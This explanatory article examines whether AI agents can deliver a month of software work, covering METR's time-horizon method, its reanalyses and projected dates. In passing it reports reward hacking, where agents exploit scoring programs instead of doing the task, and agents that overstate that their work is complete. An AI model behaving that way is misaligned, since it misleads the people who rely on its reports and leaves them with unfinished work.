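# Can AI agents deliver a month of software work on their own?

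## What counts as delivering a month of software work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. Programmers first gave agents small jobs, such as fixing a single bug, and later asked them to build whole applications. To deliver a month of software work, an agent would have to take on a project that takes a skilled person a month, finish it without help and hand over something people can use. Whether an agent can do this depends on which person the month is measured by, and on what counts as help and as finishing.

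A hypothetical company runs a booking system for dental clinics, a web application with 50,000 lines of code in 500 files. It is built on an old framework, which is ready-made code that determines how an application is organised. The company wants to move it to a newer framework without changing how any page behaves. Moving software to another language, framework or system while keeping its behaviour is called a migration. A good engineer from outside the company might need a month for this one, but the company gives it to an AI agent.

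The language model inside an agent only takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, points out that a model on its own has no memory between calls and cannot run a tool. The software around it, called the harness, sends it the assignment and a list of tools. The model produces a request, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit. Some engineers use "harness" only for this loop and "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but makers of coding products commonly use "harness" for everything except the model. Any test of an agent tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying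 evals for AI agents* notes, so either may be the cause of a failed migration.

Models handle text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A model's context window, its working memory, is the number of tokens it can refer to at once, including the ones it is producing. In early 2026 Anthropic offered windows of 200,000 tokens as standard and 1 million on some models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025), a million tokens hold a little over 75,000 lines of code. At that rate the booking system alone would fill about two thirds of the larger window, leaving too little room for a new version of the same length. Accuracy and recall also get worse as the token count grows, which Anthropic's *Context windows* calls context rot.

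An agent on a long job therefore has to continue work that the model no longer remembers. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, repeats Anthropic's comparison to a project staffed by engineers in shifts, each of whom arrives knowing nothing about the previous shift. Harnesses deal with this by summarizing the earlier text or by having the agent write notes for the next session. Anthropic built one harness in which separate agents planned, wrote and checked the code, passing documents from one session to the next.

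The booking system comes with a test suite, a set of small programs that each run one part of the application and check the result. One test books a slot, cancels it and checks that the slot is free again. The old application also still runs, so the agent can check how it behaves in cases the tests don't cover. A new product has no such reference. Suppose the company wanted an app that fills cancelled appointments from a waiting list, and asked for a minimum viable product (MVP), the smallest version that real users can use and judge. Nobody could say in advance exactly how the app should behave. The brief would specify some of it, and the rest would depend on what patients and receptionists thought of the app once they used it.

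### Whose month

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) counts a month as about 167 working hours, roughly a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. The paper came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. It introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an agent has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees begin to do enough work to justify their pay at around that point, having learned the company's code and habits.

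METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of the hours as those of someone with little or no prior knowledge of the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. The people METR paid to be timed were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from the world's top 100 universities. But they were new to the code and lacked what Kwa and colleagues call context, the knowledge that experienced employees have but that the task description omits and most outside experts could not supply. For example, a maintainer remembers which part of the program broke last time and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a proper repair.

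People who already know a codebase can fix problems in it much faster than newcomers. Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers and outside contractors took on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Across the four issues with both timings, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before anyone could merge it. The three 2024 models in the experiment succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict and less often than the maintainers' times would, which is a reason for METR to measure tasks in contractor hours.

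Those ratios probably don't hold for a whole project, because a contractor can spend nearly all of a five-minute fix finding out where things are, but learns the code over a month. If they did hold, 167 contractor hours would shrink to between 9 and 33 hours for a maintainer. No one has measured this, and the only long issue in the comparison, which took a maintainer nearly four hours, has no contractor time beside it. For the dental company, an agent could complete a month of work by METR's convention but save the company's own engineer a good deal less than a month.

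Even people with the same context take different amounts of time to do the same task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, estimates that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the measured horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would move a nominal 167-hour horizon down to about 73 hours or up to about 384.

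METR has not timed anyone on a month of work either. Its contractors were paid for up to eight hours per task. Most of its longer tasks have no timed human attempt, as one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. A contractor who wrote a task for METR explains in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that no timed person ever completed it, so the estimate rested mainly on the hours that a single playtester reported. Both were paid more if that number was higher. The contractor vouches for the playtester's honesty but dislikes the incentive. METR's update of November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI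 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but those durations are also estimates. When someone reports that an agent did a month of work, it is worth checking who came up with that figure.

### One long task or many short ones

METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so total hours alone don't make a task long. By this rule, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

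Suppose that each of the booking system's 500 files needs the same kind of change and that a contractor needs 20 minutes per file. The work would take about 167 hours, which is a working month, and the company would pay a month's fee for it. But an agent only needs to be able to finish a 20-minute task to do this work. It can start afresh on every file, so its limited context window hardly matters, and 50 copies of it can work at the same time. A mistake in one file doesn't affect the others, and a test can find it and another attempt can fix it. If the agent gets 95% of the files right, 25 need to be redone.

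Now suppose the new version is running and occasionally loses a booking. The engineer finds two pages writing to the same record at once and fixes that. Bookings still vanish, less often, and the remaining cases point to a cache problem that the first fault had hidden. Clearing the cache slows the system down, which exposes a third problem. METR gives debugging like this as its typical long task, because each new fault makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. A second engineer would need most of the first one's knowledge before they could help. An agent in its third week would need that knowledge too, long after the early evidence had dropped out of its context window.

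Most real migrations mix the two kinds of work. Before anyone can convert 500 files in parallel, someone has to decide how the new version will handle logins, shared data and errors, and a bad decision affects all 500. Someone also has to combine the pieces at the end and find out why they don't work together. If those parts take 40 hours and the files take the other 127, the project is still a month of work, but an agent needs to sustain at most 40 hours of connected effort. A report on a large migration should give both the total hours and the connected hours. An MVP tends to have a larger connected part, since most of its early choices constrain one another.

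### Four conditions for autonomous delivery

The claim that an agent delivered a month of software work on its own has four parts: the project was large enough, nobody stepped in, the result was complete, and the people responsible accepted it. A project can meet any three of these conditions without meeting the fourth.

The size condition requires about 167 hours of a METR-style contractor's time, with a note of how much of the work was divisible. Lines of code are a poor substitute for hours. Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code* treats them as a key measure of a project's size but also an easily manipulated one. If the dental company's new framework had merely renamed one function, an engineer could have written a script for the change in an afternoon. An agent that edited all 500 files without help would then have delivered only an afternoon's work, even if every page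 worked and the company released the result the next morning. The agent's running time doesn't measure size either, because a slow agent can spend a week on a small job.

An intervention is anything a person does during the run that changes what the agent does next. Writing the assignment beforehand doesn't count, and neither does watching. Suppose the agent gets stuck on the login page on the second day. An engineer reads the logs, sees that the old system encodes its session cookies in an unusual way, and tells the agent so in one sentence. The agent finishes the other 499 files alone, and the company gladly accepts the result. The agent completed a month of work, but not autonomously, because the login might not have worked without the engineer's sentence.

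Requiring zero interventions is the stricter standard and the easier one to check, though it may seem unfair because human contractors ask questions all the time. METR concedes that its measurements cannot settle which standard to use, because none of its tasks involve a back-and-forth with a person. A very long horizon could therefore mean doing the job alone or doing it with the feedback a manager would normally give. Where people did step in, what they said matters more than how often they said it. Any client would tell a contractor which time zone the clinics use, but telling the agent which file contains the bug is doing part of the job. Counts can also mislead because, as METR notes, an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will then take longer.

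Completeness depends on the final state of the software, regardless of what the agent reports. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight; the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Osmani observes that models answer yes too often when asked whether they are done. In the dental company's case, the agent might convert 480 pages properly but leave placeholders on 20 others, including the invoices. The work would be incomplete, even if the company sensibly decided to merge it and pay for it because its own engineer could write the missing pages in three days.

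Acceptance is up to the people who decide whether to merge the software, release it or pay for it, and they may refuse a complete product. For example, all 500 pages might work and pass every test, but the company's engineers could still refuse to take on the code because the agent wrote date handling separately in each file, so any later change to it would require 500 edits. An MVP could do everything in the brief and still fail because the founder will not show it to a customer. METR has found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Reports from companies show a similar gap. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of such tasks without human intervention. It adds that apparently finished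 assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

The assessment depends partly on who judges the work. In the repository experiment, Kwa and colleagues had people score each fix as they would a colleague's proposed change, from 0 for one that needed fundamental rework to 1 for one ready to merge as it stood. Scores from different maintainers correlated at 88 to 91%, while those from outside contractors correlated at only 50 to 60%. The best judges of a month of work are the people who will have to maintain it. Their review doesn't count as intervention if it comes after the run and the agent gets no feedback. If the company sends back a list of complaints and the agent fixes them, the second version may well be acceptable, but the agent had help producing it.

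## The time horizon: measuring how long a task an AI can complete

It would be extremely expensive to set up, time and judge a hundred month-long projects to test an agent directly, so METR gives agents shorter tasks. It measures how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer and reports the length at which they succeed half the time. That length has grown steadily enough for people to project when an agent will manage a month of work.

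### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules, takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to take a program that tests trading strategies and make it run 30 times faster on a graphics card without losing any features. Each task comes with written instructions and is scored automatically.

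METR then times people. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and it asks them to work as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They used only the successful ones and took the geometric mean of the times (an average on a logarithmic scale, so one hour and four hours average to two hours). On the tasks longer than a minute, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so nearly half were left out of the human times.

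The agent gets several independent runs at each task, about eight in the original paper and six in METR's current procedure, with a limit on tokens and time. METR records each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark represents human performance. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, where a model passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore any runs where they find it.

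The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If a task takes people a time *t*, the agent's predicted chance of success *p* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task that has many close relatives in the set. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

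$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a *β* of 1 would have 2 to 1 odds of completing an 8-hour task, a 67% chance. On a 4-hour task its odds would be 4 to 1, or 80%, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. On a 64-hour task its chance would be 20%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between roughly 0.8 and 1.

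The horizon measures task difficulty and is not directly related to how long the agent runs. The 50% is the agent's overall success rate on tasks as long as the horizon. According to METR, the agent neither has an even chance on every such task nor always completes one half and always fails the other. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a measured horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and found that it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

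Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same thing across 26 models. If repeated runs were independent and succeeded at the rates the fitted curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. An agent that has failed a task once will therefore probably fail it again, so a buyer who needs one particular project done probably can't rely on repeated attempts.

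### From one hour to sixteen

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By March 2025, when METR published the method, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 59 minutes, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the 7.4 doublings needed to get from 59 minutes to 167 hours would take a little over four years, until mid-2029. The paper gave a range of late 2028 to early 2031. A revised version, which included OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes, moved the range slightly, to between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

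There were already signs that the doubling time was shorter than seven months. The o3 model was well above the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days. They suspected that this was partly an artefact, because the benchmark's human times are estimates for maintainers and may be too low for the easier problems.

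Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of its 31 failed runs, a GPT-4 model from 2023 got stuck repeating an action that had already failed. The later o1 model did this in only 2 of 32, though on harder tasks. It most often failed by giving up too early, which happened in 16 runs. An agent that can recover from mistakes can get much further into a long task, so it makes sense that horizons grew as this kind of failure became rarer.

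By the end of 2025 the best models were succeeding at most of the original tasks, so METR needed harder ones. Its next version, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only 5 of those.

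The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, to 214 minutes, and lowered those of two older GPT-4 models by 35% and 57%. As a result, progress looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, although that figure still relied on the old measurements for the earliest models. METR considers the new set better, but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and that the two sets probably differ in difficulty.

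Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, was harder to measure. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its horizon estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. This is because successes on short tasks show that a model's horizon is at least a few hours, but only failures on long tasks show where it ends. METR's set had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably, according to Cotra. With so few tasks beyond the model's ability, a couple of tasks that are unusually easy or have inaccurate human completion times can move the estimate by many hours.

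The next model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a May 2026 article in the Faster, Please! newsletter. When METR added the model to its chart on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The 16-hour figure should therefore probably be read as roughly the limit of what the test can measure. The model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, well within the range METR could measure.

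### The November 2026 update

METR responded with TH2, a new set with longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They tested publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. Some of these abilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America, which cites an account in *MIT Technology Review*. In the same tests, the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

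In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design a new evaluation for AI models. METR's researchers scored their designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The weakness fits how companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check the answer, as with most code and mathematics, but is much harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

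Two tasks from AI research are weak evidence about software in general, but the distinction applies to the dental company's projects. Its migration has a test suite and a working original, so it resembles the tasks on which horizons have grown quickly. An app for filling cancelled appointments requires many decisions that no program can check, so a horizon based on automatically scored tasks is a poor guide to how well an agent would make them.

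Agents also do worse on real work than their time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026, whereas the curve for a 16-hour horizon predicts at least 67%.

### What the reanalyses changed

Two independent reanalyses came out in October and November 2026. They examined different steps of METR's calculation, and neither overturned the main trend.

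ErnestScribbler examined the human completion times, which METR's calculation treats as exact even when they come from two or three attempts or from a guess. Including that uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, as one would expect if the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded. Leaving them out would then make a task look shorter than it is. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

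An error shared by all the tasks moves every model's horizon by the same factor. If every recorded human time were half the true one, every measured horizon would also be half the true one, but horizons would still take the same number of months to double. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be ruled out from the public data. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and horizons would really be growing faster than they appear to be in METR's chart.

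METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, instead estimated the relationship from the data, replacing the logarithm of time in the formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models. They repeatedly fitted this version to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. It predicted better than the standard formula on all 12 of their measures.

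Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in this range that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for an AI. A model that went from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon had improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both moved the same distance on METR's chart. The correction matters most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and it moved some of their estimates outside METR's confidence intervals. For longer tasks, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to what METR assumed. They don't dispute the exponential growth, which doesn't depend on the formula containing any dates.

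Nguyen and Fithian's doubts about much longer tasks matter more for a month of work. The longest task in the Time Horizon 1.1 set takes about 30 hours, less than a fifth of a working month, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Their curve might have another flat stretch, for example if a month-long project mostly consists of week-long pieces that don't interact much. An agent that can do a week's work could then nearly do a month's. The curve might also get steeper, for example if small early mistakes become very hard to undo by the third week. We can't tell from the existing data which of these would happen.

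An older objection is that the tasks are too artificial. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. Witkin objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely require careful use of limited resources and rarely punish mistakes.

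METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate as on the cleaner ones. That is a fair reply to the claim that the trend exists only on clean tasks, but it doesn't fully answer Witkin, because even the messiest task in the set has an automatic score, which most real projects lack.

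The evidence therefore still supports exponential growth in horizons on well-specified software tasks and the approximate doubling time, but not the exact horizon of any one model or the assumption that a month-long task is simply a longer version of a day-long one.

### Projecting the trend to one month

A projection needs a starting point and a doubling time. The best starting point is still Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon, from April 2026. Reaching 167 hours from there takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings.

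The two obvious choices for the doubling time are seven months, from the long-run trend, and 3.6 months, which is halfway between METR's figures for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. The shorter time also matches the growth between two recent models. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 16 hours for Mythos Preview 14 months later, doubling about every 3.5 months.

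The projection must also allow for error in its starting point of 16 hours. ErnestScribbler estimates a possible systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true figure anywhere between 7 and 37 hours.

| Horizon in April 2026 | Doublings needed | One month reached, doubling every 3.6 months | One month reached, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 4.6 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
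| 16 hours | 3.4 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| 37 hours | 2.2 | December 2026 | July 2027 |

The middle row gives about 12 months at the faster rate and 24 at the slower one. Both dates are earlier than the range METR projected in 2025, mainly because the horizon grew quickly over the following year.

These dates are for 50% success on month-long tasks. By the same curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would finish about 9% of them. To finish 80%, an agent with Mythos Preview's *β* of about 1 would need a 50% horizon of 668 hours. That takes two more doublings of the horizon, which moves the April 2027 date to November 2027 and the April 2028 date to mid-2029.

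There is some indirect evidence for the period since April. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who converted Anthropic's internal index of its models' general capability into a time horizon. Todd's estimate for the most powerful models available was 30 to 40 hours. This is probably the horizon at 50% success, since Naam's comparisons imply roughly 6 to 9 hours at 80%.

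The horizon would have reached about 60 hours by November if it doubled every 3.6 months, and 32 hours if it doubled every seven months. The slower rate comes much closer to Todd's figure of 30 to 40 hours, which is a reason, though a weak one, to take the slower column of the table seriously. The conversion relies on a rule of thumb from older models, and the 16-hour starting point may be wrong. Starting from Todd's November figure, the horizon would reach one month in the summer of 2027 at the faster rate and in early to mid-2028 at the slower one.

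Other evidence points to faster progress. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported on November 5 that the company's pace of development had roughly doubled, judging by scores on well-specified tests. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR attributed most of the increase to help from AI models. If that help keeps growing, doubling times should shorten and the dates projected above will be too late.

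But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report, so outsiders can't check how strong the effect is. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress could slow down when spending does.

Cotra first expected a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026. After the February results for Opus 4.6, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such rapid progress. The website AI Productivity gives the revised forecast as more than 100 hours by the end of the year. That is far above Todd's estimate, but only a little above the 85 hours or so projected by extending the faster trend from April's 16 hours. By November Cotra was discussing an even faster scenario, and told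 readers that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra also said that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

METR may not be able to determine which forecast was right. Cotra expected colleagues there to struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure agents' true horizons, and thinks the concept starts to break down above 100 hours. According to AI Productivity, this is because a month-long project is usually dozens of smaller tasks that can run in parallel, like the file conversions in the dental company's migration. By the time Cotra revised the forecast, agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested.

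## What a one-month time horizon would let an agent do

A month was already a milestone for AI before METR drew its chart. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* proposed replacing this single threshold with a scale of human working time. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts given time *t* on most cognitive tasks. A one-second AGI would beat them at recognising objects, a one-hour AGI at exams and short articles, and a one-day AGI at tasks such as developing a new app.

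Ngo's examples of month-long tasks are founding a startup, supervising a large project, becoming proficient in a new field, making a scientific discovery and writing large software such as a new operating system. Ngo's next step is a one-year AGI, which would beat experts at nearly everything because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that don't need the full context. Ngo expected long tasks to be hard for AI partly because training on them takes more compute and time, so developers can collect less data.

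Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of using human time as a yardstick, but their horizon measures something narrower: their tasks are mostly software, and an agent passes by completing the task, even if most experts would have done it better. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticizes the many readers who took the paper as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. A one-month horizon in METR's sense would cover the software in Ngo's list, but it would be little evidence of whether an agent could found a startup.

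### Jobs of about 167 hours

Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest software tasks that could be worth paying for on their own take about an hour, and they consider an eight-hour task a valuable project. A month of work is about 21 eight-hour days. Each of the jobs below can take about that long. The rates are round numbers for illustration, and a difficult codebase could easily double the hours.

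| Job | A version that takes about a month | What shows whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Migration to a new framework | 500 files at 20 minutes each | The old application and its tests |
| Port to another programming language | 16,700 lines at 100 lines an hour | The original program |
| Small compiler, which translates a simple language into machine instructions | A university course project of 15 weeks at 11 hours a week | The language's definition and sample programs |
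| First version of a product | Ten features at two days each | The people who use it |

A founder can drop features from a first product version until the rest fits into a month, but a port that lacks a tenth of the original's functions is unfinished. Ngo's operating system belongs on the list only if it is a small one of the kind students write, because one person could not write a competitor to Linux in a month.

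An agent with a one-month horizon wouldn't necessarily be able to run a product for a year, even if the work took fewer hours than a month of full-time work. Suppose the dental company's booking system needs three hours of attention a week, or 156 hours a year. Some of that time goes on repairs that an agent could already do. The rest goes on deciding which complaints matter, talking to clinics and noticing that a change made in March caused a problem in September. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. METR's tasks have none of these features.

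### What a 50% chance buys

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks that 50% is too low a bar. He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the key problem with generative AI is reliability, which a chart of 50% success rates doesn't address. That is a good objection for anyone who would release an agent's work unchecked, but a company that checks the work first can throw away a failure and run the agent again.

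If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of four attempts would succeed 94% of the time. But agents tend to repeat their successes and failures. Suppose month-long projects divide into thirds, as tasks near GPT-5's horizon did, and the agent always succeeds on one third, always fails on another and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

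$$P(n) = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right)$$

The agent completes 50% of the projects with one attempt at each, 58% with two and only about 65% with four. More attempts can't raise the share above 67%, because a third of the projects never succeed.

Each failure also makes it more likely that the project is one of the impossible ones. The next attempt has a 1 in 6 chance of success after one failure, 1 in 10 after two, and 1 in 18 after three. Switching to another model may not help much, since Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. The company would probably do better to rewrite the assignment or give the job to an engineer.

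These proportions come from one model on tasks of about two hours. Nobody has run an agent several times on each of a large set of month-long projects, so the limit could be higher or lower than 67%.

### How success falls with length

An agent with an even chance of completing a month's work should be more reliable on a week's work, but how much more depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human.

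This is what one would expect if a task consisted of many small steps and a mistake in any of them ruined the whole. The chance of success would shrink by the same factor with every hour of work, just as a radioactive sample loses the same fraction of its atoms every hour. The 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, would be the agent's half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* would be

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

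Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. That would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice to finish a two-day task.

With a *T*₅₀ of 167 hours, the agent would have a 3.3% chance of failing in any eight-hour day, but over a month these risks would add up to a 50% chance of failure. Its 80% horizon would be 54 hours and its 99% horizon 2.4 hours. For an 80% chance of completing a month's work, it would need a *T*₅₀ of about 519 hours, or just over three months.

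Ord's model predicts that an agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon, which can be tested against the values METR publishes for both. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4, which was close enough given the noise in the data. The prediction fits newer AI models less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026. Their ratios ranged from 4.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 10 for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes.

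Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the curve that METR fits. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which reduced the ratio from about 10 to just over 4. Errors in the human completion times probably widen the gap too. Across the curves that METR considered reasonable, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Lowering the first and raising the second by those full factors would reduce the ratio to about 3.4, so the gap alone isn't enough to reject a constant failure rate.

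The stronger evidence against it comes from Hamilton (2026), who refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. This is the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If *k* is below 1, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. That persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

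The people METR timed are furthest from a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them a 0.4% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. In OpenAI's figures for its own research work, success also fell more slowly than a constant rate predicts. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026. A constant rate predicts 21% (46% squared) for tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. In March, the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with the predicted 5%. The longer tasks may have been of a different kind, but the agents did better than predicted both times.

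The failure rate might fall because an agent that has got through the early steps has understood the task. Or it might fall only on average, because some tasks are easier per hour than others, as Ord pointed out in the original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 500 hours on routine migrations and 50 hours on unusual ones. After 50 hours, it has yet to fail on 93% of the routine migrations but only half of the unusual ones. Most of the remaining migrations are now routine, so the average failure rate has fallen even though no migration has become easier. This would be consistent with GPT-5 always passing some tasks and always failing others, and would mean that a company could improve its odds by learning to recognise routine projects in advance.

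Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, with each fitting better for seven of the 14 models. The first two columns of numbers below show what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 167 hours. The last column is for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, which is roughly where the newest models are. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week.

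| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 50% horizon needed for 80% success on a month's task | Chance of completing a month's task with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 54 hours | 2.4 hours | 519 hours | 6% |
| METR's curve, *β* = 1 | 42 hours | 1.7 hours | 668 hours | 19% |
| Falling failure rate, *k* = 0.6 | 25 hours | 9 minutes | 1,104 hours | 20% |

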